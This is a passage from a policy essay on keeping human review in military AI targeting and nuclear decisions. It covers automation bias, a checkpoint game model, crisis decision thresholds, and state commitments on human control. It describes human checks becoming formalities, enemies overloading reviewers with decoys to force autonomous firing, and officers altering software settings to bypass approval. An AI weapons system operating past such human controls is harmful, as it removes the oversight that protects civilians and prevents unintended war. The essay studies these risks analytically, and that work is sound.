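Amoroso and colleagues argue that when these conditions are missing, a person's approval of the machine's decision can become a formality, even though the law still treats that person as the one deciding. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026), a review of 388 academic, military and institutional sources, similarly describes people moving from deliberating to validating options that software has produced. A review of documents can show that many writers describe this change, but not how common it is in headquarters.

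Holding officers responsible for mistakes may not make them look more carefully, although it gives them a reason to. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance with automated cockpit systems, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that attitude didn't come from the experimenters' instructions.

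The approval still has some value. A signature gives investigators someone to question and a record to examine, and even a hurried reviewer may notice something absurd. But it can do harm if it reassures people who would otherwise have worried. A minister who hears that a person approves every strike may allow a much larger campaign than one who hears that a person looks at each name for 20 seconds. A US House proposal would require Pentagon guidelines for software that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines would do more if they specified evidence and workload than if they only required a human decision.

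### Tired and frightened people

Supporters of automation reply that this compares software with an ideal reviewer who doesn't exist. Real analysts work long shifts, miss things and get angry or scared. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the Maven team had designed its tools around how people decide "under the pressure of endless data", and cited analysts' exhaustion as part of the case for the system. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct computer data during a gun battle.

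The objection to human checkpoints is strong when there is very little time to decide. If a ship's gun had to wait for a frightened operator who recognises only 80 percent of incoming missiles, the other 20 percent would get through, though software alone might have stopped them. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill to require such oversight would exempt missile defence, which seems sensible.

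Fatigue is a much weaker reason to remove human reviewers from planned strikes. It comes largely from how commanders staff the work, and an analyst can sleep before reviewing a building, which won't move overnight. If an army overworks its analysts, removing them is more dangerous than staffing the work so that they can rest.

Even if a machine outperforms a person, keeping the person can improve its decisions. The calculation with the mediocre reviewer showed that this works as long as their mistakes are unrelated and missing a real target isn't a disaster. Software can also provide the second look, and in Minab it had already raised the alert, if CNN's sources are right. Requiring planners to open a newer source before dismissing such an alert would have taken them a few minutes per file.

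Present-day models could do much of this checking by comparing every target file with current images and maps and sending doubtful files to a person. They don't get tired, and they could check thousands of files before a campaign begins. They would still need sources other than the targeting database, because a second model that read only the old file would also have identified the site as a naval base.

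## Is mandated deliberation a competitive handicap?

Checks that take a few minutes per file seem a small burden to a force that chooses when to attack, but may seem a much larger one to a force whose enemy has stopped making them. Several American officials and scholars think that a country requiring human approval would lose a war against such an enemy, and better software has strengthened their case.

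### The case that it is

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers who approve AI recommendations in a major war to behave much like the workers in an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and when they can't keep pace they hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor finds nothing unwrapped and calls for more speed.

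With enough sensors and drones, decisions come up faster than people can make them, and a queue forms. Suppose ten officers each take five minutes to review a target, so together they clear 120 an hour. If 150 arrive every hour, the queue grows by 30 an hour, and after eight hours a new target waits two hours for a decision. An enemy can create the same backlog on purpose by adding 30 cheap decoys an hour when the staff is already at full capacity.

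Officers then look for shortcuts. Hill and Gerras predict that some will approve recommendations in bundles and others will stop checking. Some may change the software's settings without permission so that it shows them less information or decides more by itself. Each shortcut hands decisions to the machine while the rules still assign them to a person. Hill and Gerras also cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, who found that people judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had picked them. Reviewers may likewise see the people an algorithm targets as less human.

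A rival without checkpoints would avoid the queue and could start the fight when it suited. In the last essay of their series, Hill and Gerras argue that Russia and China have strong reasons to become that rival. Their working-age populations are shrinking, and their governments fear an American lead and have reason to fear disloyal armies. The essay quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Early signs suggest that Russia is moving this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025, which can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

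An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that the case for machine speed is clearest in cyber operations. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker security researchers maintain to measure the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That gap fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. If the gap averages a day and varies as the vehicles' stays did in the dwell-time calculation, attackers move before a repair that waits four hours for approval in about 15 percent of cases. If the gap averages an hour, the figure is about 98 percent. The first attack may hit somebody else's network, so these figures overstate the danger to any one defender, but they show how quickly a reasonable review can become useless as the gap shrinks.

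Automation might also make a threat more believable. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes Michael Horowitz's hypothetical Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships automatically fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade line. If Moscow knew this, it would bear full responsibility for crossing. But Horowitz points out that Moscow might have thought the claim was a bluff, and Kennedy would have lost the freedom to loosen the blockade.

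### Why the faster side might lose

Acting quickly also speeds up mistakes. Horowitz told a meeting covered in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, adds that an enemy can exploit a force's reliance on automation. The 30 decoys an hour that slow down human reviewers could draw up to 30 missiles an hour from a force that fires without checking.

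Hill and Gerras support their case with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because a small error spreads before anyone can contain it. They infer that officers who improvise under pressure will cause such accidents. But a pause between steps makes the parts depend on each other less closely, since somebody can find an error before the next step relies on it. Removing the reviewers would remove this chance to catch errors along with their improvisation.

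The value of speed is also less certain than its advocates suggest. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* describes four wargames about future conflict that its writer attended, where planners assumed that speed was an advantage when the games should have tested it. This is one participant's memory, but it fits the war in Iran, where a much faster American force did not throw Iran's leaders off their plan.

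The advocates don't want machines to decide everything. The Cipher Brief article limits its argument to decisions where attackers are much faster than defenders, and accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence and logistics. Hill and Gerras write about high-intensity war, want AI to beat the best human experts in tests, and call for arms control alongside the new weapons. The claim about rivals is the hardest to answer, because a side that expects the other to drop its checkpoints may feel forced to drop its own.

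### The checkpoint game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human checkpoints or remove them. If both keep them, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one removes them, it gains 1 from its extra speed and its rival loses 2. If both remove them, they are equally fast, so neither gains or loses from speed. Each removal also lowers both states' payoffs by d, the added risk of an unintended war or disaster, because a malfunction on either side can draw in the other.

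| | B keeps checkpoints | B removes checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checkpoints | A 3, B 3 | A 1 − d, B 4 − d |
| A removes checkpoints | A 4 − d, B 1 − d | A 3 − 2d, B 3 − 2d |

If B keeps its checkpoints, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 − d by removing them, so A does better by removing them when d is below 1. If B removes its checkpoints, A gets 1 − d by keeping its own and 3 − 2d by removing them, so A does better by removing them when d is below 2.

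When d is 0.5, each state therefore does better by removing its checkpoints whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Kendall and the other advocates of speed have in mind. They are right that a state would do worse, with only 0.5, if it were the only one to keep its checkpoints.

When d is 1.5, a state that removes its checkpoints alone gets 2.5, which is less than 3, so neither wants to go first. But a state that keeps them alone gets −0.5, and it would get 0 by following its rival. Each state does best by copying the other. It should keep its checkpoints if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above

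2 − d.

That means more than 50 percent when d is 1.5, more than 80 percent when d is 1.2, and more than 20 percent when d is 1.8. A government that wrongly believes its rival has already automated will automate too, which gives the rival a good reason to follow.

When d is above 2, each state keeps its checkpoints even if its rival removes them. If d is 2.5, for example, a state whose rival has removed its checkpoints gets −1.5 by keeping its own and −2 by removing them too.

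Safer automation can make both states worse off. Suppose two states trust each other, keep their checkpoints and get 3 each. If engineers then reduce d from 1.5 to 0.8, both states remove their checkpoints and get 1.4 each. They would get back to 3 only if d fell almost to zero.

The game also assumes a single choice, while real rivals face each other for decades. With d at 0.5, a state that drops its checkpoints alone gains an extra 0.5 a year until its rival notices and does the same. After that, both lose 1 a year compared with keeping them, so six months of losses cancel a year of secret gains. A long rivalry can therefore lead both states to keep their checkpoints even when a single round wouldn't, as long as each can find out what the other has done, which is hard. War weakens this restraint because a government that expects to win or lose everything within a week has little reason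 to consider losses a year later.

### How large is d?

Nobody has measured d, and small differences in it matter a great deal. Suppose each state would lose 1,000 on the same scale in an unintended war. Then d is 1 if removing checkpoints raises the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points, and 2 if it raises it by 0.2. A difference of 0.1 percentage points could therefore decide between "remove them whatever happens" and "keep them whatever happens".

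A lack of wars can't settle the question, just as the list of narrow escapes from nuclear war couldn't show how dangerous each one was. A systematic count of failures and near-misses would help more, because they are far more common than wars. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted in June would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check these systems against enemies that adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

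The Pentagon is starting to track the harm caused by delay. On 5 November 2026 Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). These records are useful information about bases under threat, but a department that logged only delays would learn what harm caution causes without learning what harm it prevents, and would probably underestimate d. The Senate's repository would supply the missing information on what caution prevents.

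The accidents on record suggest that d varies greatly between decisions. Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, but no government went to war over it. A mistaken nuclear launch could start a war. So d can be well below 1 for a missile-defense gun and far above 2 for a nuclear launch order.

The answer also depends on whether the checkpoint works, because removing a reviewer who approves everything hardly raises the risk. The Cipher Brief article compares such reviewers to Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom the news organisation ProPublica reported on in 2025. Pentagon rules kept foreign engineers out of sensitive systems, so Americans with less technical skill entered changes for engineers in China, often without understanding what the changes did. The article recommends that commanders either slow the system down until the review is real or admit that the machine is deciding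 and design the controls accordingly. This is good advice, but commanders who want speed will find the second option much easier.

### Deciding before the shooting starts

In the game, the threshold of 1 is what a state gains by automating alone, and the threshold of 2 is what it loses when only its rival automates. Reducing that loss makes checkpoints easier to keep. If a state can cut it from 2 to 1.2, then at a d of 1.5 it should keep its checkpoints even if it doesn't trust its rival at all.

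Pre-delegating defence against incoming weapons is the most direct way to do that. A commander might authorise a system to shoot only at objects heading for a particular ship or base, within a set area and period, and up to a fixed number of shots, after which it would need new authorisation. The Senate draft would require that people can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. None of these requirements would make a defensive gun wait for approval.

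SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two examples from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, of what he wants machines to do. In one, a laser shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. This use fits the limits above very well. In the other, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael thinks an autonomous response would be low risk because it would happen in space, against something "that's trying to get you".

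The second example is much harder. Michael told senators in May that an interceptor in space could hit the missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But a missile that early in its flight is still close to the country that fired it and can look much like a rocket carrying a satellite. The machine would have to reliably identify an attack when there is the least evidence, and a mistake would destroy a rival's rocket on its way to orbit. Working interceptors could also stop a retaliatory strike, which gives the rival more reason to fire first.

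Circumstances can also change after a commander approves an attack. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt individual tanks, which a commander who approved an attack on one formation might not have authorized.

Michael rejected Anthropic's list of exceptions during contract talks because he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years. His objection was to a supplier's terms, but it also applies to any law that names particular weapons. A rule could instead define the permitted cases by the time available, whether the target is a person and whether the system is under attack. Michael seems to accept something like this, since he told the senators that policy should allow for different levels of risk.

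### Stricter thresholds in a crisis

White's advice that commanders should demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis seems to conflict with Schelling's point that a government reasonably asks for less evidence when an attack becomes more likely. The costs of each mistake resolve much of the conflict. If wrongly acting costs X and wrongly holding back costs Y, a system should act when the chance of a real attack is above

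X / (X + Y).

Suppose that in ordinary patrols X is 5 and Y is 10, so the threshold is 33 percent. In a crisis, a mistaken shot could start a war, so X might rise to 50. If Y stays at 10, the threshold rises to 83 percent. For a ship's gun firing at a possible missile over empty sea, X might be 2 and Y 100, so the threshold is about 2 percent. A force can therefore be stricter about attacking and still be quick to defend itself.

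An enemy who works out the threshold can disguise attacks to stay below it. If the system acts only at 83 percent, an attack that scores 70 gets through, so doubtful cases should go to a person instead of being treated as harmless. The enemy may then send a great many doubtful cases.

Some planners would let control shift as the fight changes. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* treats human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control as settings, with authority moving between them. A force could require human approval for each strike until too many decisions were waiting for review, then let the system fire on its own under human supervision. But an opponent can force that switch by overloading the reviewers, then show the system something it shouldn't hit.

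### Surviving the pause

In nearly every kind of fight, a country loses less by waiting if its forces can survive a first strike. Submarines give nuclear forces this ability, as do spare command posts, decoys and aircraft spread over many airfields for conventional forces. Uncrewed vessels or aircraft that stay out for months could also make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, although a country that used them would have less direct control over its warheads.

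Survivable forces don't hold territory, however. Suppose a state requires half an hour of review before any counterattack, and its rival knows this. The rival could seize a small island in 25 minutes and offer a ceasefire before the review ended. The defender would still have all its missiles, but it would have to decide whether to start a larger war to get the island back.

The best answer is to require the pause only before widening a fight. Troops on the island could shoot back at once, and nearby ships could help them, while strikes on the rival's mainland would wait for review. This still leaves a gap for attacks that don't trigger anyone's right of self-defence, such as jamming or cutting undersea cables. A government could also vary the length of its review so that an enemy couldn't time an attack to fit inside it, though that would make it harder to promise the review to anyone else.

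### Using faster machines to think longer

If a decision window lasts an hour and staff work takes 40 minutes, the commander has 20 minutes to think. If software does the staff work in five minutes, the commander has 55, and the order can still go out at the same time. Horowitz argues that this extra time matters because time pressure pushes people towards what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as quick, intuitive judgement, rather than slower reasoning.

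Commanders could make this a habit by holding an order until the last useful moment and collecting evidence until then. But as with the mobile launcher, nobody knows exactly when that moment is, so they have to leave a margin for error and will sometimes lose the target anyway.

Facts can also change during a longer review. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this problem in campaigns to influence what people believe. A decision based on a single assessment may be out of date before anyone carries it out, while a deliberately slow process can miss its chance. Software could reduce both problems by monitoring the facts behind a plan while people discuss it and alerting them when one changes, for example when vehicles with children arrive at a target building. Too many alerts would keep restarting the discussion, so staff should choose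 in advance which facts would change their decision.

Commanders may not spend the saved time thinking. If their superiors measure cycle times and log delays, they will be tempted to fire sooner. Even if they take the time, they may spend it looking at a screen they trust too much. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, treats generals who rely too heavily on their dashboards as a greater danger than killer drones. It is also unclear how much staff work to hand over to AI. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, which draws on experiments at the US Army War College, questions whether language models alone are ready to plan campaigns. Current models are probably better at this than the ones in those experiments, and to support deliberation they can collect evidence against a plan instead of writing it.

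### Where the handicap is real

How much a checkpoint handicaps the side using it depends mainly on how long that side has to act. Skipping the checkpoint does more harm when no one can undo a mistake.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | What a checkpoint may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot at a missile heading for a ship | Seconds | No | The ship and its crew |
| Cut an infected computer off a network | Seconds or minutes | Usually | The rest of the network |
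| Strike a mobile launcher | Minutes | No | Some launchers escape |
| Fire exposed nuclear missiles on warning | Minutes | No | Many of the missiles |
| Bomb a building | Hours or days | No | Almost nothing |

The handicap is clearly real in the first two rows. People can't review a shot in a few seconds, and they can usually reconnect a computer that the software isolated by mistake. Hacking back into an attacker's network is different because the effects may spread to systems the defender doesn't know about.

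For mobile launchers, whether mandated review is a handicap depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a force could hit 100 suspected launchers, and a five-minute review lets 22 percent of the real ones escape. If ten are civilian trucks and reviewers recognise eight of them, the review saves eight trucks and lets about 20 launchers go. If 40 are civilian trucks and reviewers recognise 32, it saves 32 and lets about 13 launchers go. Commanders also have to consider what an escaped launcher will do next. The case for shortening the review is stronger when a launcher is about to fire at a city than when it has fired its last missile and is driving away.

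Mandated deliberation is in theory the largest handicap in the nuclear case, but a mistaken launch would also be the worst accident in the table. Buying missiles that can survive an attack is better than buying better warning software, because a side that can still retaliate after an attack doesn't have to choose between the risk of waiting and the risk of a mistaken launch. With better software, each side would still have to act within minutes on evidence it can't fully check.

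## What have states promised about human decisions so far?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons. Governments' promises about conventional war are much vaguer, and no current commitment on military AI sets a minimum time for a decision.

### Nuclear weapons

The clearest promise between rivals came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence but did not sign a treaty, and Biden left office nine weeks later. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from July 2026, sets out this text and those of the other nuclear powers.

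The Lima sentence covers only the decision. If warning software reported an incoming attack, nobody checked the report, and a president with three minutes to decide ordered a launch, a person would still have made the decision. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have met this standard, since the local commanders it would have authorised to launch were people.

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it covers what happens before a leader hears of an attack, which is when American crews caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the three governments didn't define which actions are critical, so a government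 could decide that sorting satellite data is not critical.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the treaty review conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, "in all cases" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022, and the joint paper | The weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
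| France | Joint paper, cited again in its 2026 report | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| China | Lima, 2024, and a white paper of November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | Report to the treaty review conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
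| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

These promises differ more than the shared phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for humans would still allow software a large supporting role. Pakistan mostly spoke of what others should do, although it also endorsed a 2024 summit document with nearly the same wording as the joint paper. In China's white paper, the purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which fits the Communist Party's concern with keeping command in its own hands. A system that fired instantly on a properly authorised order would meet that purpose.

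The factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike. Horowitz thought North Korea was one of the states that might find automation tempting.

The US Congress has also written human control into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions when carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This is harder to drop than a line in a policy paper because a president can't repeal a statute. But it is narrower than the 2022 promise, because its principle of human action applies only after the president has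 decided. A positive action can be as small as turning a key. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American system for sending out launch orders already worked roughly like this, delivering the order automatically once a person had activated it.

A government may promise human control in its own statements and still reject a text written by others that calls for it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control and oversight of those systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a yes vote would not have bound either country.

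As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association. Part of the difficulty, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, is that governments haven't agreed on what "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "human control" mean. Their own positions are also often unclear.

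### Conventional war

The widest agreement on conventional forces is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It isn't legally binding. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia, the rivals that American planners worry about, haven't.

Governments that endorse the declaration agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. Senior officials are to oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and forces should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration comes closer than any other international text to describing a good review. But it doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and a government could train its officers well and then give each of them 500 targets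 a shift without clearly breaking it. The first version also included the 2022 joint paper's sentence on nuclear weapons, but the November revision dropped that sentence.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the largest powers. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not.

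American votes at the United Nations have moved the same way. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. Another passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States voted against. Russia voted against all three. The resolutions asked for reports and consultations but set no rules for weapons. They also kept the subject on the agenda in New York, where no single state can block a vote.

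Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports that states have variously proposed that people should control the weapon, its critical functions, the attack, the whole targeting process or only the final decision. Most agreed that control should mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, which would rule out the weakest forms of human-on-the-loop supervision, but they couldn't agree on what to require instead.

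In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Responsibility is easier to agree on than control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon without knowing what it is about to hit. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to draft the elements of an agreement, but did not settle whether it would be a treaty. The group's deadline is a review conference in November 2026, and its last sessions before then were in March and from late August to early September. No protocol on autonomous weapons is in force. If the parties adopt one, it will take effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and will apply only to states that accept it.

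A dispute in Geneva over how to describe human control bears directly on human deliberation. Drafts from the expert group referred to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Russia has told the United Nations that it considers human control over AI weapons "an important constraint" and that the person who decides to use force bears responsibility. But it opposes putting "context-appropriate human control", "meaningful human control" or even "predictability" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. The objection is partly fair, since "meaningful" could cover anything from a signature to a week's study. But Russia also objected to "forms and degree of human involvement", and it is hard to see how a treaty could specify a good human review without mentioning its form or degree.

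China's description of unacceptable autonomous weapons leaves a different gap. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks lists five features: they kill, they run the whole task without human control, nobody can stop them, they strike indiscriminately, and they learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding an off switch makes it acceptable. Armed forces already want to be able to stop their own weapons, so such a ban would prohibit almost nothing that anyone plans to build.

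### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomy in conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials chose "appropriate" so that the level could vary with the weapon and the situation. A human-supervised gun defending a ship needs no approval for each shot. Senior officials must review many other autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so the review often takes place years before anyone fires the weapon.

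The directive deals with weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, so decision-support systems such as Maven mostly fall outside it. Yet a person approved the target in both the reported 20-second decisions in Gaza and the strike on the Minab school, which was based on an outdated file. An American commander could approve a strike in 20 seconds without breaking the directive, although the law of war would still require feasible precautions.

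The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive by itself. The 90-day deadline for its latest update had passed by late September. Congress requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved. These reports let American legislators check some of what the Pentagon does, but they are of little use to Beijing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to put human-in-the-loop requirements into law before the military deploys more of these systems. A law would at least stop a new secretary from removing the requirements alone, at a time when Hegseth has told his staff to treat slowness as the bigger risk.

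### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI after President Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Guancha's *The Biggest Risk of AI Is China Overtaking the US* (2026), a Chinese news report. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments used nearly identical terms to announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

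The White House wrote that the United States and China had "established" their AI dialogue and would meet again "by November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It called the subject "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue and will hold the next exchange "in November 2026". The differences are trivial, and the matching texts at least show that both governments accept the same facts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

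Each government described the incident channel in a single sentence, and neither explained what counts as an incident, who answers, how quickly, or whether weapons are included. If two navies' drones had just fired on each other, a message that no officer had ordered the firing could lower each side's fear of attack. But the channel would have to reach someone who knew whether an officer had ordered it, and that person would have to reply. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

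The two armed forces may get a more useful arrangement from a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which they agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". The Chinese ministry listed it separately from the eight agreed points. The announcement gave no date for the memorandum and didn't mention AI, and none of the eight points covered human control over weapons.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

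Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and a leading figure in the AI talks, had said he hoped to use the meeting to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix's *Bessent: US to Consult China on "Super Intelligence" at Shenzhen APEC* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both aims concern accidents with AI in general.

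On 20 November Bessent announced a more ambitious agreement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in three ways in a CNBC interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved.

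Bessent treated the three promises as one, but they would restrict different things. Under the first, a navy would break the agreement whenever a ship's automatic gun shot down a missile without human help, and both navies have such guns. The second would allow these guns but might still ban drone swarms from choosing their own targets in a large attack. The third would allow almost anything once the fighting had started, and it is hard to think of a major military operation that began without human involvement. A president who approved the opening of the campaign against Iran would have satisfied the third promise for all 13,000 targets.

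China's account is more modest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries "should" cooperate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The state news agency presents this as Xi's view of what ought to happen, and doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement on AI. Xi had used the same phrase at the White House two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

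*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement on military decisions would work. Bessent's version of the agreement is broader than the 2024 Lima commitment because it covers conventional war, but it is weaker in form. Both governments published the same sentence in 2024, whereas the 2026 military promise appears in one minister's television interview but not in Xinhua's account of the meeting.

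The two leaders may well have agreed on something when they met. Bessent had little obvious reason to invent an agreement, and Xi's public words are compatible with one. But a Chinese general reading Xinhua's account would find nothing about keeping a person in a targeting process.

Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In June, though, he had told a New York audience that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. By that reasoning, China would become less willing to talk if the American lead shrank. His argument also gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that any restraint Washington proposes is meant to preserve the lead.

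### Promises with a clock

The texts also differ in who has to do what and in how hard they are to abandon.

| Commitment | What a person must do | Covers conventional war? | Legal force | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Control critical actions before and after the decision | No | Political | No outside body |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Be trained and use judgement | Yes | Political | No outside body |
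| Directive 3000.09, 2023 revision | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Yes | Pentagon rule | Congress, partly |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political | No outside body |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Act to carry out the president's order | No | US statute | Congress |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Be involved, at least in "major" operations | Yes | One minister's spoken account | No outside body |

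An official could meet the requirement in any row of the table within seconds. Governments have promised longer delays before. In 1913 and 1914 the American secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, negotiated cooling-off treaties with some 30 countries. The parties agreed to send disputes to a commission, which normally had a year to report, and not to go to war until it had done so. In the Covenant of the League of Nations, in 1919, members promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war.

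Those promises specified a length of time rather than the quality of anyone's thinking, and outsiders could tell when a government broke them. In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, and within days the Council found that it had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The dispute had begun ten months earlier, and Italy had spent much of that time shipping troops to East Africa.

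## How could a promise to deliberate be made credible?

When Italy broke its promise to wait in 1935, foreign governments could see its troops crossing into Ethiopia. Foreign governments today would not see an officer approve a target without reading the file, or a commander turn off the software's approval requirement. A human checkpoint consists of software settings and a staff procedure, and a force can drop both in moments without moving any vehicles.

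A drone that finds and tracks targets by itself but waits for a person's "go" signal might need only a software switch to attack without it, according to *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for a group of scientists who want to ban autonomous weapons. Inspecting the code wouldn't solve this problem, because armies would find it far too intrusive and could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left, as *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out.

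Older arms control mostly dealt with physical objects. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that AI has no comparable measurement that experts would all accept.

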